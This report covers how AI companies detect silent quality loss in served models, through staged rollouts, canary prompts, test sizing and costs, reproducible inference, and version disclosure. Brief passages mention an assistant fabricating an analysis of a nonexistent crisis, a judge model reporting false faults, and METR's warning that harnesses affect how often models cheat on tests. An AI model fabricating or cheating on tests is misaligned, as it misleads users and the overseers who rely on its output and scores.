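Anthropic promised both more testing and more checks in real use. More of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code, and it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every system prompt change. Any change that might make Claude less intelligent would also get a soak period and a gradual rollout. Because Anthropic announced these stages only after the faults, the episode is better evidence for user reports than for staged releases. A gradual rollout might have exposed the caching bug, but only if engineers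 had compared resumed sessions on the old and new versions.

### How the Claude Code team releases changes now

The Claude Code team relies heavily on colleagues as its first users. O'Reilly reports that the team ships new versions to staff many times a day, and that its internal feedback channel gets a message every 5 to 10 minutes around the clock. One engineer set up Claude to look for reports that nobody had answered within 24 hours and propose fixes.

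In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), the product's head said in July 2026 that a feature must keep enough active users inside Anthropic before it is released to the public. The team also turns the most important complaints into evaluations. For example, a complaint that Claude stops after two of five steps to ask whether to continue can become a test that later versions must pass. The team is still not completely confident that a given change to the system prompt is an improvement.

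*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the rest of the process. Each change goes through automated tests, reviews by Claude and, if it is risky enough, a human review. Staff then use it behind a flag, a switch that can turn a feature off without a new release. Next it goes to customers on the "latest" release channel, and later to those on "stable". From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to undo fell by more than 40%.

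That result can't be credited to gradual release alone, because the team was also improving its automated reviews. If the number of changes had exactly doubled and the share undone had fallen by exactly 40%, engineers would still have undone 20% more changes in total. The share undone also leaves out changes with faults that nobody has noticed, since engineers would have had no reason to undo them.

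### Complaints about Codex

OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about its coding tool, Codex, the previous autumn. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither the team's own use of the product nor its main metrics showed an obvious problem. The team expanded its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that had produced it, and was soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI also moved all its staff to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, to reduce the number of possible causes.

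Engineers found a bug in the sampling code and later confirmed that it explained reports of the model switching languages mid-answer. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tibo also describes tests on each type of hardware, which showed that some older machines performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using them. This result supports testing each path separately, although the team might not have run the hardware tests without the complaints.

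The team found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline. Users' longer conversations were being summarized more often, which made the model less accurate, and users were connecting it to more tools. Complaints can therefore rise because people are using a product differently, as well as because the product is faulty. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* adds that when users think a model has got worse, the cause is often in the surrounding software or infrastructure.

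### Silent faults in a system with 4,286 tests

A study of a much smaller system also supports watching the product. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent the results to its owner through chat apps. It had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while every automated indicator looked normal. The failures stayed hidden for 13 hours to 60 days. A person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of them.

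In one incident, a malformed character broke a request to a model. The program wrote the error message to its results channel, so the next step treated the message as source material. A model looking for patterns in the day's notes then wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The owner received the analysis in a routine digest.

The longest failures arose from interactions between components. Claude Code's caching bug also arose this way, from an interaction among the product's memory, the API and the model's reasoning. Engineers may test each part thoroughly and still miss a combination nobody thought of.

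These results are little help in estimating how many faults tests prevent, because Wu included only incidents that had got past the automated checks. The system's owner, who was unusually attentive and knew what its output should look like, noticed most of the faults. Wu presents the 70% as proof that a person can outperform a mature set of tests and does not expect the same share elsewhere.

Tests did better at stopping old faults from returning. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them, while the checks added afterwards would at least partly block the same kind of fault in 13. This fits Raindrop's complaint that tests cover known problems, but it is also a reason for a company to keep the tests.

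A company might try to replace the attentive reader with another model. Wu set one up to criticize the previous day's output, and it found real faults, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own code. But a flaw in how it sampled text also made it report that text had been cut off when it had not. Wu warns that such a judge can fail in all the same ways as the system it judges, so engineers should plant faults to check that it detects them. Planting faults also revealed that 67 of the system's ordinary checks had been running empty code, and passing, for months.

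### Comparing health before and after a change

During a staged release, engineers can also mistake existing faults for damage caused by the change. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*, describes a rollout of firmware, the low-level software that controls hardware, across a large group of machines. After six days it stopped automatically because too many machines in one zone had failed to restart cleanly. Those machines had been stuck for hours before the update reached them, and the restart only revealed this. The team changed the check to ignore machines that were already unhealthy and finished the rollout nine days later. Vashishtha's rule is to compare a machine's health with its state before the change.

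On its own, a before-and-after comparison can also mislead. Google calls it risky when a company replaces the whole system at once, because anything else that changed in the meantime will affect the result. A company can avoid both problems by recording the earlier state of the updated servers and of a control group. Suppose that the updated servers happen to be older machines, and that these are the shares of canary prompts they fail:

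| | Before the update | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated servers | 2.8% | 3.0% | +0.2 points |
| Control servers | 1.0% | 1.1% | +0.1 points |

The difference between the two changes is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 points, which may be due to chance. Comparing only the results after the update would suggest that the update raised the failure rate by 1.9 points.

Comparing a canary with a control group will not reveal an earlier fault that damaged both equally. According to *canary analysis* (2018), Google's automated service checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either is healthy. Scheduled tests that compare current scores with those from launch could reveal such a fault.

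### Testing before the first users

Vashishtha uses staged releases but does not trust them to find most bugs. Health checks in production catch obvious failures, such as a machine that doesn't restart, but many serious faults appear only when hundreds of chips work together under full load. Each release therefore runs on machines reserved for testing, which switch between the old and new versions 20 times over four days. They switch repeatedly because returning to an old version can also fail if other components have changed.

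Companies that build AI products also often combine the two approaches. Fin's *why not just ship it* says that every change to its customer service agent, even one line of a prompt, has to pass three stages. The company replays past conversations, runs an experiment with real customers and then releases the change gradually while monitoring it. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* recommends using evaluations to choose the best version and an experiment to confirm that users benefit. It also suggests running the automated judge on the experiment's data to see whether users did better with the version the judge preferred. That would help with Wu's problem of knowing when to trust a judge.

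### Late reports and quiet paths

User reports arrive only after users have received bad answers, and the company may take weeks to act on them. Claude Code's lower reasoning effort lasted 34 days, and the caching bug lasted 15. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first struggled to distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Users also can't always confirm a fix. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one person reported that the model was catching errors again but could not tell whether anyone had fixed it.

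Some users never see the answers. A Reddit commenter quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a programmer notices a drop in quality during a conversation, but in an automated pipeline the drop may stay hidden until three tasks later. By then, the error may look like a fault in a different step.

Paths with little traffic are harder still. Suppose that users normally give 2% of conversations a thumbs-down and that a faulty release raises this to 2.5%. The company gives the release to 5% of the path's traffic and keeps the other 95% as a control. For an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of conversations it needs on the new release is about

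*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.025 × 0.975 + (0.02 × 0.98)/19] / (0.025 − 0.02)² ≈ 8,000

The first two numbers are standard constants for those two probabilities, and 19 is the size of the control group relative to the canary. A path with a million conversations a day would supply 8,000 in about four hours, while one with 2,000 a day would take 80 days. Giving the release to half of the smaller path's traffic would cut the wait to about two weeks but expose about 14,000 conversations to the fault instead of 8,000. Canary prompts don't have this problem, because the company can send as many as it likes down a little-used path.

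### Faults that begin without a release

A gradual rollout can't expose a fault that begins when nobody is releasing anything. In Google's figures, changes in user behaviour triggered 9% of the outages, gradual loss of performance 5% and hardware 2%. Another 5% followed changes at an outside supplier, and customers may not hear about such changes in advance.

One of Wu's incidents began when the assistant saved notes in a file whose name the system reserved for control instructions. Because the file was no longer empty, the system told the model to answer every message with a short code, which another component removed. The owner received no replies for 13 hours, although nobody had changed the software. The stuck machines in Vashishtha's firmware rollout had also failed before any update reached them, and the rollout revealed the failures only because it happened to restart the machines.

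## Would continuous tests have caught the known faults, and at what cost?

People who favour continuous testing assume that silent failures are common enough to look for and that a company can afford the test requests needed to find them. Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults of 2025, and when complaints about Claude Code began in March 2026, the company could not at first reproduce the problems in its evaluations or in its staff's own use. Sceptics can cite both cases, but the evaluations were only the ones Anthropic had at the time. Whether better tests would have caught the faults can partly be calculated.

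### How common silent failures are

Nobody has measured how often live inference paths fail silently. The figure that most resembles such a measurement comes from *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026), which labels 50 failures of AI systems by cause, severity and how people discovered them. Fourteen are composites that Bajaj built from anonymized company cases and left out of the main count. The other 36 come from court documents, regulators' filings, academic papers, company postmortems and the press. Bajaj calls a failure silent if no alert fired and somebody found it through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. Nineteen of the 36 (53%) were silent by that definition.

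That percentage does not apply to inference paths, because many of the cases have little to do with serving a model. One is a lawyer's brief with citations ChatGPT invented, and another is the British Post Office's accounting software, which dates from 1999. Five of the 19 silent cases are failures of evaluation itself, which Bajaj defines as silent. Without that class, the silent share is 14 of 31, or 45%.

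Infrastructure is the class closest to a serving fault, and none of its four cases was silent. But four cases are too few to show that silent infrastructure faults are rare. Even if half of all infrastructure faults were silent, a sample of four would have a 1 in 16 chance of containing none. Anthropic's 2025 faults were in its infrastructure and lasted for weeks.

The sources also skew the sample, because courts and regulators mostly see failures that did serious harm, and a silent failure that nobody noticed never reaches a public record. Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer later put 20 of them in the same classes, but checked only their causes, not whether each had been silent.

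Pandey and Singh catalogued five gateway failures, two of them silent. They accepted a report only if it was specific and had a lasting primary source and a fully explained mechanism. They found dozens of candidates in three gateways' issue trackers, but only three met these criteria, all from LiteLLM. The other two failures came from their own stress tests of conversation memory and retries.

They found no acceptable report of a fault in model behaviour. Complaints that a model has got worse rarely explain the cause, and a search of gateway trackers would not have found Anthropic's account of its compiler fault, so two in five should not be treated as a rate. One of the two silent faults was in a program that stored conversation histories. It worked almost perfectly with five simultaneous sessions, but with 100, the sessions overwrote one another's histories, and the measure of how well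 conversations kept their context fell to about 28%. Every request still returned a success code, and a test on a quiet server would have passed.

*Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) gives a firmer number, though for downloadable models. It tested all 305 eligible files from 15 lines of models in Ollama's official library. Each file was tested on 15 short programming tasks, and suspicious ones were then tested on a full set of 164. Seven files, or 2.3%, did not work. Six of them solved no tasks and the seventh solved six, yet they produced text at normal speed. One file, when prompted for a one-line function to measure the length of a string, returned an introduction, the function's first line and a description, but no working code.

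All seven were heavily quantized versions of models with at most four billion parameters, and they made up about 15% of the 48 such files in the library. Patodiya rebuilt five of the seven from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the quantization recipe had ruined the models, not file corruption. The library was still offering those five files unchanged two months later.

A downloaded file stays broken until somebody replaces it, but a live path can break and recover between two tests. Patodiya's 2.3% figure also covers only near-total failures. One 2-bit file passed the screen with 13 of 15, then solved 10 of 49 further tasks, compared with 28 for a 4-bit version of the same model.

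For live services, the closest we have to a fault rate comes from the log probability survey by Chauvin and colleagues. It found 37 suspected changes, which were not necessarily faults. That is 0.86 per endpoint per year, ranging from 2.2 at Fireworks to none on 19 OpenAI endpoints.

### Reaching a fault and recognizing it

If a share *q* of requests goes to a faulty server, the number of random requests that gives a 95% chance of reaching it at least once is

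*n* = log 0.05 / log(1 − *q*)

The Claude routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests, so a test would need 373 requests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. In its worst hour, when it affected 16%, 18 requests would be enough. A company that sends two canary prompts every five minutes would send 373 in about 15.5 hours and 18 in 45 minutes. On Bedrock, where the rate peaked at 0.18%, it would need 1,663 requests, which would take nearly three days.

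Reaching the faulty server is the easy part. Unless the company can see which server sent each reply, it has to compare scores. Suppose that a healthy path answers 90% of a test set correctly and a fault lowers this to 87%. That is about the size of the drop that Anthropic eventually traced to one line of Claude Code's system prompt. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of prompts on each side of the comparison is

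*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.90 × 0.10 + 0.87 × 0.13] / (0.90 − 0.87)² ≈ 1,770

By the same formula, a 200-question suite, run once on each side, can reliably detect only a fall of about 10 points.

A fault that affects few requests is far harder to detect, because the unaffected replies dilute its effect. Anthropic's postmortem does not report how much worse the misrouted replies were, so the table uses assumed accuracies of 80% for the wrong servers and 90% for the right ones.

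| Where the test prompts go | Share reaching the wrong servers | Fall in the overall score | Prompts needed on each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface, early August | 0.8% | 0.08 points | About 2.2 million |
| Public interface, worst hour | 16% | 1.6 points | About 5,900 |
| Straight to the affected servers | 100% | 10 points | About 200 |

For the first three weeks, no affordable benchmark run through the public interface would have revealed this fault in its score. About 200 prompts sent straight to the affected servers would have revealed it, but somebody would have had to think of sending short prompts to servers meant for very long ones. The company would still need to send requests through the public interface to check the routing.

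### False alarms

A 5% risk of a false alarm is tolerable for one test, but a company that tested each of the 144 paths in the earlier example daily would get about 7 false alarms a day (144 × 0.05). About half would be apparent improvements, which it could ignore. The other three or four would look like faults, and engineers who had to investigate that many every day would soon start ignoring the alarms.

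The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted risk by the number of tests. Each path then gets a risk of 0.05/144, or about 0.035%, and the constant 1.96 in the formula becomes 3.58:

*n* = (3.58 + 0.84)² × 0.2031 / 0.03² ≈ 4,400

Here 0.2031 is the sum in the square brackets above. The company now has at most a 5% chance of any false alarm on a given day, but it needs 4,400 prompts a day per path, or about 634,000 a day for all 144 paths.

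It could instead keep the shorter test and repeat it whenever a path fails. Two false alarms in a row in the same direction would occur on some path only about once every five or six days, and the tests would use about 268,000 prompts a day. However, the chance of catching a real 3-point fall would be lower, at 64% on the first day and 87% by the second.

Repeating a test helps only if the second result is independent of the first. If the company compares every run with the same 1,770 answers recorded at launch, and the model happened to do unusually well that day, every later run will look like a decline. The baseline should be much larger than the daily test, or come from a fresh run of the reference model. A very large baseline also reduces the daily requirement from 1,770 prompts to just under 1,000, because nearly all the remaining noise comes from the daily test.

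Besides chance, errors in the scoring program can also cause false alarms. Patodiya's scoring program ran out of time on one slow task and marked it wrong for every file in the library. Correcting this cut the number of files that failed the first screen from 50 to 39.

### The price of a full run

In early 2026, the endpoints on which Chauvin and colleagues tried their B3IT method charged an average of $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Suppose that each test prompt has 500 tokens and each reply 1,000. One prompt then costs

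500 × $0.38/1,000,000 + 1,000 × $1.20/1,000,000 = $0.00139

A run of 1,770 prompts costs about $2.50, and a run of 4,400 costs about $6. The table below uses the longer run. Its second row uses the higher prices that Chauvin and colleagues assumed for GPT-4.1, and its third row allows for a model that reasons at length.

| Price per million tokens (input, output) | Reply length | One path, one run | 144 paths, one day | 144 paths, one year |
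|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.38, $1.20 | 1,000 tokens | $6 | $880 | $320,000 |
| $3, $12 | 1,000 tokens | $59 | $8,600 | $3.1 million |
| $0.38, $1.20 | 20,000 tokens | $106 | $15,300 | $5.6 million |

These are customers' prices, which an outside auditor would have to pay. A host testing its own service pays only for the chip time. If it answers a billion requests a day, 634,000 test prompts of ordinary length add about 0.06% to its traffic, so computing cost is a weak reason for a company of that size not to test. The same schedule would add 63% to the traffic of a host with a million requests a day, although a host that small is unlikely to have 144 paths.

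### Getting the same answer from fewer prompts

Asking both sides the same questions helps a great deal, because questions that both get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about the difference between them. If *d* is the share of questions on which exactly one side is right, and the fall to be detected is 3 points, the requirement is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *d* / 0.03²

Suppose the damaged path loses 4% of the questions and gains 1% by luck. Then *d* is 0.05 and the company needs about 440 questions instead of 1,770.

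How much pairing saves depends on how often a healthy model's answers change between runs. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model the 1,319 problems of the GSM8K mathematics test at three levels of server load, using greedy decoding throughout. The wording changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33, or 2.5%. For a larger Llama model, the final answer changed on 16. Pairing would work well in such cases, but it would save almost nothing in Du and colleagues' comparison of BF16 with FP16, where changing the format altered whether one model was right on 19% of the problems.

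A company can also stop a test as soon as the result is clear. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose a path has a well-established score of 90% and the company wants to detect a drop to 87%. The test keeps a running total, subtracting 0.034 for each correct answer and adding 0.262 for each wrong one. It raises an alarm if the total reaches 2.77 and passes the path if the total falls to −1.56. The test needs about 310 prompts on average for a healthy path and about 410 for a damaged one, whereas a fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 670. Chauvin and colleagues suggest a related method, the CUSUM chart, for tracking log probabilities.

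Unlike an ordinary test, these limits account for repeated checking. An engineer who runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after each fifth of the prompts, and stops at the first significant result, will raise a false alarm about 14% of the time.

The biggest saving comes from running the expensive test only when log probability tracking raises an alert, as Chauvin and colleagues suggest. Hourly tracking of 144 paths would cost about $20 a year. If every path produced alerts at their survey's rate of 0.86 a year, there would be about 124 alerts a year. Following each one with a 4,400-prompt run, at the lower price, would cost about $760 a year instead of $320,000.

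A company testing its own inference paths would probably get more alerts than the survey counted, because the survey included only very large jumps and engineers may change the serving software often. But the company would know about those changes in advance, and it can read its model's log probabilities even if customers can't. A more serious weakness is that a signal from the first token misses some faults altogether, probably including the top-k fault.

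Many paths also share components. The 144 paths in the example combine only 14 components: three chips, four regions, three sellers, two context lengths and two numeric formats. Testing every chip with every region takes 3 × 4 = 12 paths, and 12 well-chosen paths can also cover all the other pairs of components. With only 12 tests to correct for, each needs about 3,100 prompts, so the daily cost falls from $880 to about $52.

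This works for a fault in one component, such as a bad configuration on the TPU servers, or in the interaction between two components. It can miss a fault that, like the top-k fault, occurs only when three or more conditions are present at once.

### Reproducible inference

Tests need so many prompts because even a healthy model's replies vary. If the same prompt always produced the same reply, bit for bit, a single altered reply would prove that something had changed. A fall from 90% to 87% means that at least 3% of replies are different, so 99 prompts would give a 95% chance of seeing a changed reply. The replies would not need scoring, and random variation would cause no false alarms.

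In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab released kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model using these kernels gave identical output in 1,000 runs, but throughput fell by about 61.5%. LMSYS built its faster SGLang mode on the same kernels and hoped to reduce that mode's slowdown from 34% to below 20%.

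*LLM-42* (2026) showed in January why companies rarely used such kernels to serve customers. When one request out of eleven needed a reproducible answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. It proposes a system that generates tokens at normal speed, checks them with the additions in a fixed order, and regenerates any that do not match.

By November 2026 the slowdown was much smaller. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels already give the same result for any batch, and that results change when the serving program switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, chooses the kernels in advance. With Detent, each token took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as in normal service, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times in the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch shape constant and reports 5.4%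 to 6.9% more latency, while *CoRun* (2026) pads batches for a similar purpose. DeepSeek wrote batch-invariant kernels for its own model, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead as minimal.

The bits match only within one deployment. A company that serves a model on both TPUs and GPUs would need a separate record for each, and would have to replace those records after every intended software change. Detent's speed also depends on the traffic. One workload took 4.17 times as long with settings tuned for another workload as with its own settings.

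Making only the test requests reproducible could save money, but if this means running them on special kernels, the test no longer covers the kernels that customers use. Making every request reproducible lowered throughput in Detent's overload test by 5.5% for one model and 6.6% for the other. These losses are about a hundred times the 0.06% of capacity that the full testing schedule would take from the large host above, so for such a company, cheaper tests alone are not enough reason to make every request reproducible.

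The benefits for training may justify reproducible inference. Reinforcement learning can fail when the serving program and the training program compute slightly different probabilities for the same text. In one of Xin and colleagues' experiments, the reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 under ordinary inference and reached 0.843 with Detent. A company that adopts reproducible inference for training and uses the same system for customers also gets cheaper tests. It might have noticed the top-k fault sooner too, because a reply that changes with the batch is by definition a fault in a reproducible service, whereas it looks like harmless rounding in an ordinary one.

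### The known faults against the tests

The verdicts in the table below are judgements, since nobody has reproduced these faults and run these tests on them. They assume the schedule suggested earlier for a single path, with 576 canary prompts a day, a 200-case regression suite and batches of 2,000 shadow requests. They also assume the tests send requests the way customers do, which for Claude Code and Codex means through the product itself. "Likely caught" means likely caught within a few days.

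A regression suite can miss a fault that was present from the start, because the fault becomes part of the baseline. Azure's copy of vLLM may have ignored the reasoning setting from the beginning. In that case its scores would never have fallen, and only a comparison with another host or a reference model would have revealed the problem.

| Fault | Canary prompts | Shadow evaluation | Regression suite |
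|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers, 2025 | Likely caught, if the test records the server: about five strays a day at 0.8% | Unknown: depends on how much worse the misrouted replies were | Likely missed at 0.8%: fewer than two strays in 200 cases |
| Stray characters in Claude's replies, 2025 | Likely caught, unless very rare: a program can spot Thai in an English answer | Likely caught: thousands of varied replies give the fault many chances to appear | Likely missed, unless it checks for stray characters: one odd word may not change a score |
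| Claude's most probable token dropped (top-k), 2025 | Likely missed: the same prompt could pass many times in a row | Likely caught on Haiku 3.5, with TPUs and customer-sized batches; unknown on Sonnet 4, where Anthropic could not reproduce it | Likely caught by a direct test of the top token at many batch sizes; likely missed by ordinary scores |
| Lower default effort in Claude Code, 2026 | Likely missed: short questions need little reasoning | Likely caught: hard tasks would show the difference | Likely caught: Anthropic measured the loss before release |
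| Claude Code's reasoning cleared after an idle hour, 2026 | Likely missed: a new conversation has no idle hour | Unknown: the replay would have to include the pause | Likely missed: Anthropic's own end-to-end tests passed |
| Word limits in Claude Code's system prompt, 2026 | Likely missed: a 3% drop is too small for a few simple prompts | Unknown: depends on how many full coding tasks it compares | Likely caught by a broad suite; Anthropic's narrower tests missed it |
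| Codex switching language mid-answer, 2025 | Unknown: one or two affected sessions a day, and a short answer may end before the switch | Likely caught, with a language check: up to five affected sessions in 2,000 | Likely missed: at most one affected session in two runs of the suite |
| Azure ignoring the reasoning setting, 2025 | Likely caught, if the test compares reply lengths at two settings | Likely caught: a reference model would score higher at high effort | Likely missed, if the baseline already contained the fault |
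| Missing marker in vLLM's prompts for Kimi K2, 2025 | Likely caught: most of the expected tool calls never came | Likely caught: Moonshot's service made five times as many calls | Likely caught, if the expected answers come from Moonshot and not from the faulty path |
| LiteLLM disrupting the cache, 2026 | Likely missed by the host; likely caught by a customer who counts cached tokens | Likely missed: the replies stayed correct | Likely missed: the scores did not change |
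| Non-working files in Ollama's library, 2026 | Likely caught: nearly every answer was wrong | Likely caught: the unquantized model works | Likely caught: Patodiya's 15 tasks flagged all seven |

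## What users should be told about changes in serving

A company can check its own paths with thousands of test prompts, but a customer whose coding assistant has started making mistakes often knows only the model's name. The company could help by identifying the exact model version, numeric format and host behind each reply, giving notice of changes that may affect replies, publishing test results for each path, and reporting quality problems as well as outages. Companies already publish some of this, though not always where customers will see it.

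### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship model, Codex users complained that it was using up their paid allowances unusually fast. Thibault Sottiaux, the engineering lead for Codex and the "Tibo" who wrote the 2025 account of its faults, replied on X. Latent Space's newsletter *Codex usage up >10x in 6 months to 7M users* (2026) summarizes his reply and the users' theories. The table separates what OpenAI confirmed from what others reported or inferred.

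| Claim | Support for it |
|---|---|
| The context limit in Codex fell from 372,000 tokens to 272,000 | OpenAI confirmed this and blamed side effects of the larger limit on billing and usage |
| Experiments changed how much the model reasoned | OpenAI confirmed that it had reversed some experimental changes |
| One experiment cut a hidden reasoning setting from 960 to 128 | A news aggregator reported the figures; they are not in Latent Space's summary of OpenAI's reply |
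| At high effort settings, the model used too many helper agents | OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed overactive multi-agent behaviour |
| Long contexts, helper agents and fast mode together drained allowances | A user known as Theo inferred this, and later corrected a detail about billing |
| OpenAI deliberately weakened the model | Some users inferred this; OpenAI did not confirm it |

The hidden setting, called "juice", controls how much the model reasons. If OpenAI changes it, a customer who always selects "high" may get a different amount of reasoning from one day to the next. In its summary, Latent Space does not say how many customers were in the experiments or whether their answers got worse. A customer who had bad results that week therefore still couldn't tell whether an experiment caused them.

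Vaughan (2026), in *The Context Window Gap*, reports that the context limit fell on 13 July without advance notice, and that OpenAI corrected the figure stored in the Codex program five days later. After subtracting the 5% that Codex holds back as a safety margin, the usable space fell by 27%, from 353,400 tokens to 258,400. Descriptions of connected tools can take up 100,000 tokens, and a developer with that many would have lost more than a third of the remaining space, which fell from 253,400 tokens to 158,400.

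When a conversation outgrows the available space, Codex replaces it with a summary, a step known as compaction. OpenAI already knew from the 2025 investigation Tibo described that repeated compaction makes the model less accurate, and it had added a warning to the product. Vaughan still considers the smaller limit sensible, because models use material in the middle of a very long input less reliably, and long inputs are expensive. But he thinks OpenAI should have announced the change.

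Vaughan wrote a week after Sottiaux's reply, but he attributes the cut to OpenAI balancing cost against quality and doesn't mention the billing problem. Even a developer who had studied the change closely could miss the company's explanation when it appeared on an employee's social media account. The blogger minimaxir makes a similar complaint about Codex's weekly allowance, which OpenAI reset six times in two weeks, generally without announcing it on the company's own channels.

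Some users asked OpenAI to list context changes in the Codex changelog. They also quoted Sottiaux as saying the larger limit would return within days, and they were still asking for it in early August. Others, including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the reply as unusually open.

### One name for two models

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI changed the version of GPT-5.6 Sol that Plus and Pro subscribers use for ordinary chats. OpenAI said in *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that the version behind Codex and ChatGPT Work would stay the same. Both versions kept the name GPT-5.6 Sol, so a subscriber who asked the same question in Chat and in Codex could get answers from two different models.

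A system card is a model maker's published report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026) labels the versions of GPT-5.6 "July" and "August" and lists which products use each. It does the same for GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model whose August version became the default for free users. Without this information, an auditor might compare Chat with Codex, find a difference and wrongly report a fault or a substitution.

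A model's behavior can change substantially while its name stays the same. The August card gives results for three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that the new ones replaced. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 83.9% of the original version's replies complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 85.2% for the May update and 96.7% for the June update. A parent or school that had read only the original result would have underestimated how often the model students were using in July complied in these tests.

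The August version of Sol scored 90.1% on the same test, a statistically significant drop from June. OpenAI published this result but added that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried the model with real users. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

### The configuration behind a score

A version name is not enough to interpret a score, because the settings also matter. The August card used different settings for different tests.

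| Tests | What OpenAI tested |
|---|---|
| Safety, such as mental health | August versions at the lowest reasoning setting |
| Disallowed content | The same, without the safeguards that surround the model in production |
| Biology and chemistry | August versions at maximum reasoning |
| Cybersecurity | Near-final versions at maximum reasoning |
| AI self-improvement | No new tests, because Sol's capabilities were similar to the July version's |

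OpenAI reports scores at the lowest and highest effort settings because, it says, the lowest covers the vast majority of use and the highest gives an upper bound on what the model can do. But a subscriber who moves ChatGPT's new effort slider to the middle gets a configuration that neither set of scores describes. For the July models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) shows how performance changes across effort levels. It also has a change log and dates a later addition, so readers can tell which results OpenAI published at launch.

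Comparing the two cards is still difficult. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical questions from clinicians, Sol scored 60.5 in July and 54.0 in August. The August card runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort and capability tests at the highest, but this benchmark measures both, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from a different model and how much from less reasoning. The score tables also don't list the chip, region or numeric format.

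In part of the July card, OpenAI came closer to predicting what users of a particular product would get. It took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the last reply in each, and used a program to look for disallowed content. From the results, it forecast, for example, that 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. When OpenAI used the same method to estimate GPT-5.5's known rates, the median error was a factor of 1.2. The sample contained only text conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, so it provides little evidence about Codex or the API.

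Settings can matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a public set of puzzle games with the benchmark's official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's own harness. The official harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, much as Claude Code's caching bug did, and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and used compaction.

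OpenAI wants benchmarks to use the settings in its products, because its customers get those settings. The benchmark's organizers chose a plain harness to make comparisons between models fairer and weaknesses easier to see. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting scores measure different things, and a leaderboard that labeled either score only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would mislead people.

Outside evaluators can help by describing exactly what they received. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that it had API access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and to a version without guardrails, and that it could see the model's raw reasoning. It also names the kind of harness it used and warns that a harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats on tests. Artificial Analysis discloses even more about its reference models, which it can do because it runs them itself.

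### Status pages, version names and format labels

Status pages were designed mainly for outages. OpenAI reports availability as a total across all customer tiers, models and types of error, according to the notice in its *Elevated error rates for GPT 5.5 in Codex*. If one path carried 1% of requests and failed completely for three hours in a 30-day month, total availability would still be 99.996%. A silent failure would not lower the figure. A high figure shows that most requests got a reply, but not that the replies were good or that a particular path was working.

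Individual incident notices can be more specific. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) names a model and three affected API services, including the one that processes large batches of requests. Eight minutes after OpenAI posted it, the notice described only a "potential issue", so customers could not tell whether to expect slow replies, errors or worse answers. Anthropic's August 2025 notice about Opus 4.1 named the symptoms, so an accountant who had used the model that week would have known to recheck the work. The most useful notice would also give the start and end times and the inference paths and share of requests affected.

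Version names can help a customer rule out a new model as the cause of a change in behaviour. Some names are aliases, which the maker can later point at a different model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol*, for example, requests for "gpt-5.6" go to Sol. A dated version normally fixes the weights, so a customer who uses one can be fairly confident that the model hasn't changed. But a change in behaviour may still come from elsewhere on the inference path, as it did when Claude's replies got worse in 2025.

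Even a complete version name would omit many of the settings a user can choose. The AI researcher Raschka counts three GPT-5.6 models and six effort levels in OpenAI's apps, plus a choice between Work and Codex and another between standard and fast service. If every option worked with every other, that would make 3 × 6 × 2 × 2 = 72 configurations. The effort labels also differ between products. The API's run from "none" to "max", while the apps' run from "Light" to "Ultra", which is one step above "Max".

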